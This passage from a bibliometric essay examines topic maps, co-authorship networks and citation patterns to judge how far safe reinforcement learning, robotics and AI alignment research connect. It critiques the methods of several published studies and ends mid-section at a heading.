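The cobot map covers only a small part of human-robot interaction. Haghighi and colleagues' search found 2,195 records. Adding "human robot interaction" and its abbreviation increased the number at least fortyfold, which was too many to screen, and many of those records were about service robots or other machines outside their subject. Research on how robots learn from people could be common among the records they left out, so its absence from the cobot map would be weak evidence that it is rare in human-robot interaction research.

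One roboticist, Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does connect these maps. Liang and Cheng single out a paper she co-wrote on dividing factory work so that it is both fast and easy on the worker's body, and she is among the most cited authors in the cobot review. *AI Safety for Everyone* includes her paper "Transparent Value Alignment", and another of her papers, on explaining AI systems to their users, is the ninth most cited in the collection that Azmi and colleagues studied. Shah's work shows that a researcher can contribute to both robot safety and alignment, but if many did, the workplace maps would presumably contain more traces of alignment.

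### Why the maps disagree

The maps disagree partly because a paper's group depends on the other documents in the collection, so the same paper can have different neighbours on different maps. Three-quarters of the posts and papers that Kirchner and colleagues set out to analyse were forum posts. K-means gives every document equal weight, so several of the five clusters probably separated kinds of forum writing, leaving only the rest for inverse reinforcement learning, robot control and safe exploration. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, the main contrast was with papers on classifiers and attacks on neural networks, and safe RL stood out because its papers use many terms from control theory. On the workplace map, all research on robots that learn would be a minor topic beside exoskeletons.

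A keyword map also cannot identify "reward farming" and "reward hacking" as the same problem, as a human reader can. This is one reason *AI Safety for Everyone* could put reward learning and constrained reinforcement learning in one category by hand, while its term map showed a group for safe reinforcement learning and none for alignment.

The way the collections were chosen also exaggerates the contrast between alignment researchers' interest in robotics and roboticists' interest in alignment. Alignment researchers had already selected the robotics papers that interested them, so these papers were the most likely to resemble alignment research. The workplace studies covered a part of robotics in which few machines learn their goals. Alignment researchers may indeed follow robotics while roboticists ignore alignment, but a map of papers from the main robot-learning and human-robot interaction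 conferences would be a much fairer test.

The 72 safe RL papers are the best evidence of this kind, because the search did not depend on whether a paper concerned alignment. About four of them, or 6%, deal with recognisable alignment topics. The sample is small and ends in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

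## What co-authorship networks show

Topic maps show what researchers write about, but not whom they work with. Abbeel appears on a map of alignment and as an author in a collection of safe RL papers, but neither shows whether his co-authors in one field have published with people in the other. Co-authorship networks can show this. Three studies have drawn them for AI safety or a related subject, but none sorts the researchers into safe RL, robotics and alignment.

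### The 200-paper canon

For *What holds AI safety together?*, Anna Thieser and her fellow PhD students hand-picked a canon of papers by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They linked every pair of people who had written a paper together and weighted each link by 1/√(n−1), where n is the paper's number of authors. A link from a five-author paper therefore counts for 0.5, and one from a 101-author paper for 0.1.

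More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, a group in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. Thieser and her colleagues think a small number of people with several affiliations keep this group connected. They identified these people by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. People with more than one affiliation across their papers were under 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career.

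Part of this overlap follows from the definitions. If a person has only one paper in the corpus, all their co-authors are linked to one another, so no shortest path runs through that person and their betweenness is zero. A person with one paper also can't have different affiliations on different papers.

The percentages are consistent with each other only if at least five in six authors have a betweenness of zero. A full quarter of the authors would be 454 people, and 60% of that quarter would be 272, but at most 181 people can have several affiliations. A fairer test would compare people who changed institutions with other authors of two or more papers.

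The network of institutions looks similar, with 95.6% of them in one component. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but elite universities ranked well above them on a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected institutions. The assortativity coefficient, which is 0 for random mixing, was only 0.087. Thieser and her colleagues take this as a sign that collaboration between universities, companies and non-profits holds AI safety together.

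The coefficient does not measure separation by subject matter. A university robotics lab and a university alignment group both count as academic, so a wide gap between them in the network would not affect the coefficient.

### Objections to the canon

The LessWrong commenter josh l objected that the corpus has an unstated rule of including what LessWrong, a Berkeley research centre and the compilers of two other reading lists treat as canon. The commenter pointed out that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite *Concrete Problems* alone. Even after strict filtering, those papers would be a much larger and quite different population.

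Thieser replied that every sample chosen by judgement is opinionated, so the team had asked for feedback. The team had considered using citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of posts and preprints. They also found co-authorship easier to interpret, and they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

That is a reasonable defence of studying how a canon's authors collaborate, but it gives less support to the 95% figure as a description of the whole field, because the team found some of the papers by searching for prominent researchers on Google Scholar. Any further paper by a researcher already in the corpus is connected to it from the start.

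Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research fellowship programme MATS, thought 200 papers was too few and estimated that adding those listed by MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. He also suggested that universities might look central partly because these programmes use mentors from elsewhere. Thieser's team agreed to check, since fellows may give their graduate school as their affiliation.

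Kidd's additions would probably bring in more alignment papers and few from robotics. Safe RL papers could also have entered the canon through the bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), one of the reading lists the team used as a check. CHAI is the Berkeley research centre in josh l's comment. The Future of Life Institute's *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* leaves out safe exploration because it is less neglected, and refers readers to CHAI's bibliography for extensive references.

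CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* covers research the centre wanted to encourage, along with background reading. The statistics Thieser's team reported don't separate out safe RL, control and robotics papers, but the team published its full list of papers, so anyone could label these and see where their authors appear in the co-authorship network.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

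Roytburg and Miller used a corpus more than thirty times larger and did not choose papers by reputation. They labelled papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together, and kept only authors with at least two papers. This left 1,233 safety authors, 1,003 ethics authors and 2,328 mixed authors.

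If the safety and ethics authors had chosen partners at random from these two groups, the chance baseline B and the assortativity coefficient r would be:

$$B=\left(\frac{1233}{2236}\right)^2+\left(\frac{1003}{2236}\right)^2\approx 0.505,\qquad r=\frac{0.831-0.505}{1-0.505}\approx 0.66$$

The measured homophily of 83.1% is about 33 points above chance. This is a strong division, slightly stronger than the one Newman found between racial groups among couples in San Francisco.

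But this calculation ignores the mixed authors, who are 51% of the total. The published figure doesn't appear to count them as a separate group either. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the groups, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1%, with no links for a third group.

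By the published definitions, no links between safety authors and ethics authors should exist. If a safety author and an ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both their labels, so at least one of them would become mixed. Roytburg and Miller still report such links, presumably because they assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards, but they do not describe such a rule. The baseline hardly depends on how they assigned mixed authors, because the link counts implied by their percentages give 50.6%.

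Over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities. But one stray keyword such as "copyright" or "misinformation" is enough for a safety author to count as mixed, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one. Only 9% of authors with a single paper were mixed.

### Papers, paths and bridges

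Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking those that shared an author. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, which gives a coefficient of about 0.40. Only 46.5% of safety papers' links were to other safety papers, so they shared authors with ethics papers slightly more often than with each other.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a few bridge authors who make the literature look more integrated than its researchers are. However, anyone who writes one purely safety paper and one purely ethics paper is a mixed author by definition, and there were 2,328 mixed authors. The paper network may simply count people who are classed as belonging to one side in the author network.

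The distances between authors are also less one-sided than the headline figure suggests:

| Pairs of authors | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops | Within 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One safety, one ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five hops, an ethics author is more likely to have a path to a randomly chosen safety author than to another ethics author. Safety authors are closely connected with each other, which accounts for much of the gap between same-field and cross-field pairs. At seven hops, this gap is no longer statistically significant.

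The abstract mainly emphasizes that the connection is fragile, with 5% of papers responsible for over 85% of bridging links. The underlying results are for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 1% lie on 58.0%.

Most of this concentration comes from a few people who have very many co-authors and would connect almost any two groups drawn from the network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths, so the division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points.

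Removing the 400 best-connected authors sharpens the division, raising homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. The most prolific researchers are evidently more likely than others to work across the division, which fits the large number of mixed authors.

### Where safe RL ended up

The corpus has no robotics or control conference and no keyword specific to safe RL, so a safe RL paper had to match a broader keyword, such as "formal verification" or "mathematical guarantees", to be included. The language model that checked each paper was instructed to count work on making advanced AI "robust, reliable, and behave as intended" as safety.

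A safe RL paper that passed both steps would normally have gone on the safety side, with alignment. But a paper about a person supervising an agent might use the phrase "human-in-the-loop", an ethics keyword, and would then count as mixed.

If a safe RL researcher and an alignment researcher, both on the safety side, write a paper together, their link counts as internal to safety and raises the 83.1%. More co-authorship between safe RL and alignment would therefore make Roytburg and Miller's network look more divided, so the 83.1% can't serve even as a rough substitute for the missing figure.

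The proceedings version, published in July 2026, links to the code and filtered data. Someone could use these to split the safety group into safe RL and alignment, then run the tests that Roytburg and Miller ran on safety and ethics. This first measurement would take little work, but the filter had already removed any safe RL paper without a matching keyword.

### A scattered field close to robotics

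The third network comes from research on human-AI teaming, in which people and AI systems work together on a task. It overlaps with human-robot interaction and, unlike the other two, does not start from AI safety. For *Networks of the Future*, Zhou and Karaman (2025) searched the Scopus database for variants of "human-AI teaming" in titles, abstracts and keywords. Cleaning the results left 966 publications from 2003 to 2025, by 2,860 authors.

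The largest component contained 540 of these authors, or 19%. The rest belonged to 474 smaller components, 64 of which were single authors with no co-authors. Zhou and Karaman compare the 19% with published figures of 57% for computer science and 93% for biomedical research, and describe human-AI teaming as severely fragmented.

Nathan McNeese, who has 37 publications in the corpus, lies on about 35% of the shortest paths between authors in the largest component. Zhou and Karaman warn that the field would break up further if he left. In a statistical model, the odds of two authors collaborating in 2025 were about 70 times higher if they shared a subject area and 967 times higher if they shared an institution.

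I put little weight on the finding that fragmentation is getting worse. The largest component fell from 6.6% of authors in 2022 to 4.4% in 2025, but it had only about 30 people in each year, so one paper with many authors could change the percentage. In the 2022 model, the estimated effects of shared institution and shared subject are also exactly the same size, in opposite directions, with the same standard error. This suggests that the model could not separate the two effects.

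### Why the pictures are opposite

The canon's co-authorship network looks almost completely connected, while the one for human-AI teaming looks fragmented. The method of selecting papers could produce much of that contrast even if researchers in both fields collaborated equally often.

| Network | How papers got in | Papers | Authors | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Picked by hand as a canon | 200 | 1,815 | Types of institution |
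| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords and a language model, twelve conferences | 6,442 | 20,690 (4,564 in the author network) | Safety and ethics |
| Zhou and Karaman | One phrase and its variants | 966 | 2,860 | Institutions and subject areas |

Team size is one reason. The canon has 1,815 different people on 200 papers, so it must average at least nine authors per paper, whereas Zhou and Karaman report an average of about four. Each additional author gives a paper another chance to connect with the rest of the network.

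The search phrase can also make researchers look more isolated than they are. Suppose the four members of a robotics lab write one paper that mentions human-AI teaming and ten that don't, including several with co-authors from other labs. The search finds only the first paper, so the four appear to work only with each other. A canon has the opposite bias, because the people choosing it look for well-known work and well-known researchers tend to write together.

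A co-authorship study of safe RL and alignment could find a fragmented or a well-connected network, depending on how it selects papers. A search for "safe reinforcement learning" would return papers by many small teams but miss their other work, so the network would look fragmented. If the study instead used a list of papers that alignment researchers admire, the network would look well connected because the list would include the few safe RL authors they already know.

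The size of the largest component would not be a good measure of contact between fields even if the corpus were perfectly chosen. If two fields each have 900 connected authors, one person who has written with somebody from both joins them into a single component.

### People who publish on both sides

Jaime Fernández Fisac, who wrote *Human-AI Safety* with Andrea Bajcsy, is one of several well-documented examples. From 2013 to 2018 he did a doctorate in control and robotics, working on collision avoidance. According to CHAI's profile of him, *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, he was also a student at the centre, where he worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to help a person whose goal it has to learn.

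Earlier solutions assumed that the person and the robot were both perfectly rational and had coordinated in advance. Fisac and his colleagues, including Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, assumed instead that the person acts to teach the robot, and that the robot interprets those actions as teaching. Their results suggested that this makes robots better at collaborating. CHAI says Fisac hoped work on safe robots would produce insights into long-term AI safety.

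He later worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and now directs Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory. His page, *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, lists both safe robot learning and the safety of AI in dialogue among his interests. He was also programme co-chair of the 2026 conference where Roytburg and Miller presented their network.

Dragan approached the subject from human-robot interaction. *Anca Dragan*, her speaker biography for the learning and control conference L4DC, describes a lab that develops algorithms for robots working with and around people, partly using optimal control. It also lists her as one of CHAI's principal investigators. She later became director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

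Dragan worked on alignment problems without sharing every belief common in the field. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she was highly sceptical that AI progress at the time could be extrapolated to general AI soon, but she worried about harmful side effects, which she thought could be catastrophic for society even with narrow systems. Some of her papers might be hard to classify under Riedel and Deibel's rule, which includes work motivated by the safety of transformative AI.

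One paper's author list shows Stuart Russell's link to robotics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell released "The Off-Switch Game" in November 2016, three months after CHAI opened. The paper is about whether a robot will let a person switch it off. Its four authors would form six links on a co-authorship map, and three of them are among the leading names in Kirchner and colleagues' agent-alignment group.

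These examples are not independent, because Fisac, Dragan, Abbeel, Hadfield-Menell and Russell all worked at Berkeley, most of them at or with one centre founded to make AI beneficial to people. The examples are good evidence that a group of roboticists and alignment researchers worked together there for years, but they are not five separate signs that the fields had met.

A paper can also span two fields without adding a co-authorship link between them. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac argue that control theory has rigorous methods but relies on hand-built models of people, while AI research has much richer models of people but no mature way to analyse how a system and its user affect each other over time. Both come from robot safety, so their paper adds a link only within that field.

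In September 2025, the SIA Lab, which studies the safety of control systems, announced a paper on using reachability to detect and steer misalignment in language models. Reachability is a method for working out which states can lead to an unsafe one. Three months earlier, the lab had released a paper applying it to autonomous systems. The method moved from one field to the other within a single lab, whether or not any co-author came from alignment research.

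### How much contact a few bridges provide

How separate the fields look depends heavily on the measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 2,000 safe RL authors and 1,000 alignment authors, and ten people publish in both fields. Those ten are 0.5% of safe RL authors and 1% of alignment authors. But if each has 20 co-authors in safe RL and another 20 in alignment, with no overlap, then 200 safe RL authors (10%) and 200 alignment authors (20%) have written a paper with one of the ten.

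By that standard the fields look reasonably close, and almost all authors might belong to one component. But only 0.5% of safe RL authors have published any alignment research. If the ten bridges are the only connection between the fields, removing them leaves no path from one to the other.

Which figure matters depends on the purpose of contact between the fields. Ten people can bring a useful method into a new field, because others can learn it from their papers, but they are too few to review every paper on the subject or supervise more than a small share of its students. Most researchers in either field would also still have no colleague to ask about the other.

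Authors who publish in two of these fields may not combine ideas from both. Abbeel's safe RL paper on penalty weights, for example, does not. Shared authors show a stronger form of contact only if they write papers that use ideas from both fields, as "The Off-Switch Game" does.

Most of the documented links are in reward learning and human-robot interaction. The main examples from control are Fisac and the SIA Lab. None of the people described here is mainly known for constrained RL, and none comes from research on industrial robots and workplace injuries. Alignment researchers may have contact with those two areas, but these networks and biographies provide almost no evidence of it.

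## Who cites whom in papers, surveys and forum posts

Reference lists are the most direct record of whether researchers who never write papers together still read each other's work. No one appears to have published a count of citations between safe RL and alignment, or between either of them and robot safety. The closest measured case is again AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked whether papers in each field refer to the other field at all.

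### Passing mentions between safety and ethics

In the study's corpus of 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Safety researchers therefore seem to refer to the other field more often. The two sets of papers are almost equal in size, so size cannot explain the difference.

Different reference list lengths might explain a gap like the one between 25% and 40%, even if researchers in both fields were equally interested in each other's work. If every reference had a 1% chance of going to the other field, a paper with 30 references would have a 26% chance of citing that field at least once, and a paper with 60 references would have a 45% chance.

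Most papers that made these references engaged little with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an OpenAI language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework). The model scored 95.4% of the papers below 3 on both scales, and the researchers classed these as disengaged.

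The other 163 papers fell into three groups. Seventy-two presented the concerns of both fields side by side, with little discussion of where the fields disagree. Another 59 addressed the disagreements and tried to connect the fields, while 32 rejected the other field's position. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in this last group.

About 85% of the papers that mentioned the other field did so only in passing, but a count of cross-field citations would have included them all.

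However, the scoring rules are strict. Under the model's instructions, using the other field's concepts or methods does not count as engagement by itself. For example, an ethics paper that studies how companies train chatbots on human feedback gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses AI safety as a field. A paper that treats borrowed techniques only as technical ingredients can score at most 2 for integration.

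Under the same rules, an alignment paper that used safe RL's penalty weight λ to train a chatbot would count as disengaged from safe RL, though most engineers would call that contact. The 95.4% figure reasonably measures how rarely safety and ethics researchers discuss each other's positions, but it would be a poor guide to how often two technical fields use each other's work.

### How reliable the scores are

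To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers it had first placed outside the disengaged group and 100 random papers from inside it. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

The human raters then read the model's reasoning wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if it convinced them. This raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower, first-round figures are the better test, because the raters had not yet seen the model's arguments. Neither pair of κ values measures agreement on whether a paper refers to the other field, and the 75% and 60% depend on that judgement.

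The main result would still hold if the model had misclassified a fair number of papers. If 2% of the papers in the disengaged group belonged outside it, that would be about 67 papers, and a random sample of 100 from the group would contain only about two of them. Moving all 67 out would raise the share of papers outside the group from 4.6% to about 6.5%.

How papers treated the other side varied greatly by subject. Reward modelling and learning was a topic in 25% of the papers that tried to connect the fields and 38% of those that rejected the other side, but only 10% of the disengaged papers. Robustness to attacks was a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers and in none of the 91 that tried to connect the fields or rejected the other side. Safety and ethics researchers engaged with each other, and argued, about whose values a machine should learn. Most documented contact between robotics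 and alignment has also come through reward learning, so the topic may simply attract people from several fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used embeddings to compare titles and abstracts year by year. They found that the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose more uniform. The make-up of the safety corpus may also have had an effect, because the search for their earlier review ended in November 2023 and later safety papers come only from the laboratories and researchers they chose.

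In this comparison, safe RL is grouped with alignment on the safety side. Unsafe exploration is one of the concerns that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost only in safety papers. Their data are public, so someone could separate safe RL from alignment and ask the same questions again.

### Six alignment works in a safe RL survey

Surveys are a good place to look for contact between fields because they are meant to cover everything relevant. The table below shows whether each of six well-known alignment works appears in the reference list of *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). This is a small original check and does not come from a published study.

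Earlier sections introduced five of the six works. The other, "Risks from learned optimization", is a 2019 paper on how a trained model might come to pursue a goal of its own. The last column describes how Gu and colleagues use each work in their introduction.

| Alignment work | In the list? | Use in the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Almost certainly | Source for the term "AI safety"; cited again on robot safety |
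| "Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" | Yes | One of three sources for a definition of a safe agent |
| "The Off-Switch Game" | No | None |
| "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" | No | None |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Yes | Named as a benchmark |
| "Risks from learned optimization" | No | None |

Three of the six appear in the preprint's reference list, counting *Concrete Problems*, which is almost certainly the work that Gu and colleagues cite for "AI safety". Later versions may have a different list. One survey is far too small a sample to estimate a citation rate, and it gives no information about surveys of human-robot interaction or about how often alignment surveys cite safe RL.

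The choice of marker works affects the result as well. The same list includes at least four other works from alignment or the wider AI safety literature:

- "AI safety via debate", on having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.
- "Unsolved problems in ML safety", a 2021 research agenda.
- "Multi-Principal Assistance Games", on machines that serve several people at once, which Russell and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote.

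A different six could therefore have produced anywhere from zero to six matches. At least seven of the more than 300 references are to the alignment literature. Safe RL researchers had clearly come across alignment by 2022, but it was a very small part of what they cited.

### What those citations do

Gu and colleagues begin with five definitions of safety. Under the fourth, agents are safe if "they act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". They cite three alignment papers in support, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, debate and reward modelling. But a few pages later they state the goal of safe RL formally using the CMDP, which has no term for human desires, so the mathematics does not use the alignment definition.

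Gu and colleagues treat control theory quite differently. They discuss a 2021 survey of safe robot learning by Lukas Brunke and others, which distinguishes constraints that a robot must always meet from those it must meet with a certain probability or may occasionally break. They go through the survey's control methods one by one, citing examples of each. They also describe Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable, as one of the main ways to find a safe policy.

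Gu and colleagues depend on control theory for a whole family of methods, but on the three alignment papers for one definition. A database would not show this difference because it would count each citation equally. The difference further supports treating safe RL and control-theoretic safety as one literature.

Other safe RL surveys also cite alignment work only in passing. Kushwaha and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* in their introduction, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite it to support a remark about losing money. If *Concrete Problems* is the usual alignment reference in these surveys, a citation count would show a steady link between the fields that consists mostly of citations in opening remarks.

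Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) rely more on *Concrete Problems* in their alignment survey, *AI Alignment*. They cite it to support two steps in their argument, first in the introduction when they explain reward hacking, and again for the point that a system can pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions even if its reward was specified perfectly. They also give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning its own subsection, while Gu and colleagues mention it in a single clause.

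Yaodong Yang of Peking University co-wrote both surveys. He has also worked on constrained policy optimisation for groups of agents, a core safe RL topic. This makes him an example of someone known for constrained RL who has also worked on alignment, which the co-authorship evidence lacked. Even so, the safe RL survey uses alignment mainly as background, at least in its introduction.

### Alignment papers that cite safe RL

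Citations also go in the other direction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cites a paper on exploring safely with Gaussian processes alongside "Corrigibility" and two research agendas from the alignment institute MIRI. The Gaussian process paper is relevant because safe exploration is one of the problems that the gridworlds test.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites *Trial without error*, the paper on human intervention that the alignment researcher Owain Evans co-wrote. *Trial without error* has "safe reinforcement learning" in its subtitle and is one of the 72 papers that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues collected as safe RL. A study that sorted papers by title would count this citation as alignment research citing safe RL, even though alignment researchers wrote both papers.

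Safety Gym, a standard set of safe RL test environments, raises a similar problem. Gu and colleagues and *AI Safety for Everyone* both cite its paper, "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, is one of the paper's three authors. A citation to Safety Gym could be evidence of contact with safe RL or of interest in work by people already known in alignment.

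A count of citations between the fields would need to record authors as well as topics. It could then be repeated without papers whose authors have published in both fields. If most of the citations disappeared, a small group of people would account for most of them.

Some recent papers draw on both literatures. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a Lagrangian method, safe RL's usual weighted penalty, to language models. It cites "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" and "Safe RLHF", a paper that combines safe RL with training on human feedback. The work comes from a University of Massachusetts Amherst lab whose name includes both "Aligned Learning" and "Robotics". The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research, help fund the lab.

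*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) has a similarly mixed reference list, which includes *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Ng and Russell's early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, and a paper on learning barrier certificates, which are closely related to control barrier functions. These papers show that such mixed reference lists exist, but two examples cannot show how common they are.

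Broad surveys can make the fields look closer than they are. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) covers the safety, robustness, privacy and security of AI agents. It cites the 2015 survey of safe RL by García and Fernández, a paper on shielding (blocking an agent's unsafe actions), "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" and "Constitutional AI" (Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles). This adds one to the co-citation strength of every pair of these works.

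### Citations that databases miss

Forum posts make any citation count less complete. Citation databases take in publications that have standard records and formal reference lists, then match each reference to another record. A forum post usually has neither and links to papers in the text instead, so the database doesn't register those links.

Citations of forum posts are also hard to track. Ji and colleagues credit a 2022 work by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for the idea that a model might become aware of its own situation. This is almost certainly her long forum essay on how AI could take over. A database that has no record for the essay can't link the reference to it.

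Blog posts have the same problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and *AI Safety for Everyone* both cite a 2018 Medium post by DeepMind's safety researchers. A database that leaves out blogs misses this shared reference, so its count of the bibliographic coupling between the two papers is one too low.

Forum writing can influence a corpus that excludes it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include no forum posts and acknowledge that they may miss shifts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. But they chose laboratories and individual researchers partly by using a 2024 LessWrong review of technical AI safety, with authors listed under names such as "technicalities" and "Stag".

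The missing posts could bias a count in either direction. Suppose alignment researchers publish 1,000 papers with 20 references each and 2,000 forum posts with 10 links to research each, so that papers and posts each contain 20,000 citations. If 5% of the papers' references and 1% of the posts' links go to safe RL, the true share is 3%, but a database without the posts would show 5% and overstate alignment researchers' interest in safe RL.

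This direction is probably more likely, because Kirchner and colleagues found that applied alignment work appeared mostly as preprints and theory mostly on the forum. But there are counterexamples, such as a forum contributor who found a safe RL paper through an alignment newsletter. A database would normally miss that link.

### Turning posts into preprints

One remedy is for authors to turn their posts into papers. A post on the Alignment Forum urged them to put suitable work on arXiv, arguing that more people would read it, build on it and perhaps criticize it from outside the alignment community. Citations would then attract more readers, some of whom would cite the work too. The author did not think most LessWrong posts belonged on arXiv, but saw many that would fit, and estimated that submitting one could take less than an hour if everything went well.

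Some submissions were rejected. One researcher wrote a post analysing grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it, but the moderators rejected it as a "blog post". They also rejected a properly typeset version. Another author hired someone to convert a series of posts on brain-like AI. It was also rejected, and the author put it in a different repository.

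Converting a post into a paper can also take far longer than an hour. One author estimated that a post about why people work on the theory of agents had taken less than 20 hours to write, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. A collaborator spent another 20 to 60 hours on it. Much of the extra time went into adding text, figures and citations, which the collaborator considered real improvements. Moving a post to arXiv can therefore change the citations it makes as well as those it receives.

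The same collaborator illustrated what a preprint can gain with a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it. The paper began as a forum post, and received seven citations in its first year and 50 more after that. The move to arXiv may not have caused the citations, since people are more likely to convert their best posts. Two newer papers that also began as forum posts had no recorded citations yet.

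A commenter with experience of machine-learning publishing suggested that posts that took less than 300 hours of work should usually stay off the server. If authors follow that advice, databases will include the largest forum projects but miss quick notes, in which a researcher might mention a useful robotics paper without planning to write about it formally.

### Academic work that alignment papers overlooked

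Missing citations are harder to find than existing ones, because the searcher has to know what a paper could have cited. A LessWrong contributor looked for them in four alignment topics, using what they called a quick but informed search of academic research. They mainly concluded that alignment preprints often fail to mention relevant peer-reviewed work that uses different terms.

| Alignment topic | Related academic research |
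|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its outputs) | Formal verification and formal explanations of neural networks |
| Debate between AI systems | Argumentation and formal dialogue games |
| Value alignment, including training on human feedback | Social choice theory and reasoning with preferences |
| Cooperative AI (helping machines and people cooperate) | Game theory, multi-agent systems and fairness |

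Debate is the clearest case. "AI safety via debate" proposes that two systems exchange statements and a person decides which one gave the better information. Argumentation researchers had already studied such exchanges for about two decades, using exact rules for which moves are legal and when a claim counts as accepted. According to the contributor, the preprint mentions none of this research. Other researchers later formalised debate using two frameworks from that tradition, so the older work was useful.

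Gu and colleagues cite the same debate preprint for their fourth definition of safety. A database would therefore link the preprint to safe RL, but it would not show that the preprint lacks links to argumentation research.

For value alignment, the contributor criticised a preprint that used some ideas from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, but then dismissed the field as inadequate. A citation count would also record this as contact between the fields. The pattern did not hold for cooperative AI. Although the post was written to point out gaps, the contributor thought a major preprint in that area had covered earlier research well, and suggested only adding recent work on fairness.

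Safe RL was not one of the four topics, and the contributor mentions it only in a closing note, as part of academic research on safe autonomous systems. The section on interpretability is closer to control theory, because it recommends methods for checking whether an agent controlled by a neural network stays within safety bounds for a given number of steps. This is a form of reachability analysis, which the SIA Lab has since applied to language models.

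One commenter compared the complaint to asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited research on mice. Researchers should know the other work exists, the commenter argued, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. The commenter thought research on preferences was a less clear-cut case, because researchers are trying to solve a practical problem and have to decide which earlier attempts to compare with their own. Even so, the commenter expected that a paper on learning values would rarely need a comparison with, for example, prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. The contributor replied that nobody needs to cite everything generally relevant, but authors should at least search briefly for closely related work.

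The objection has some merit for interpretability. Proving that a network's outputs stay within certain limits is a different task from explaining how the network produces them, although the contributor argued that the two could help each other. The objection is much weaker for debate, because both literatures cover how to judge an exchange between two arguing agents.

The contributor's post does not show how common such omissions are. One person chose the four topics and the examples, without counting how many papers missed related work or how many cited it. A similar check for safe RL could take alignment papers that try to keep a model's average harm below a limit and count how many cite work on constrained Markov decision processes.

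## How the evidence changed after 2020

Alignment papers that limit a model's average harm are recent, and the first to borrow the method openly from safe RL appeared in 2023. Before then, nobody measured how separate the fields were, but a count from early 2020 shows which topics researchers included in AI safety.

### The picture in early 2020

Juric and colleagues counted publications from 1985 to 2019 in three databases, using a separate search for each topic. They refined the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Value alignment and safe exploration were much smaller but also growing.

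Juric and colleagues listed value alignment under specification, which is about giving a system the right purpose, and safe exploration under robustness. The only survey they listed for safe exploration was García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe RL. Their 2020 count of AI safety research therefore still had a category that covered part of safe RL.

The searches are a poor measure of either topic's size. The search for safe exploration required that exact phrase and "AI", in any field of a record. In Scopus, one of the three databases, this normally includes the reference list, so a paper could be counted just for citing another paper with the phrase in its title. The search for value alignment required the word "ethics", which many technical papers on reward learning don't need. Juric and colleagues did not search for constrained RL or robotics, or count citations between topics.

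### Growth at the machine-learning conferences

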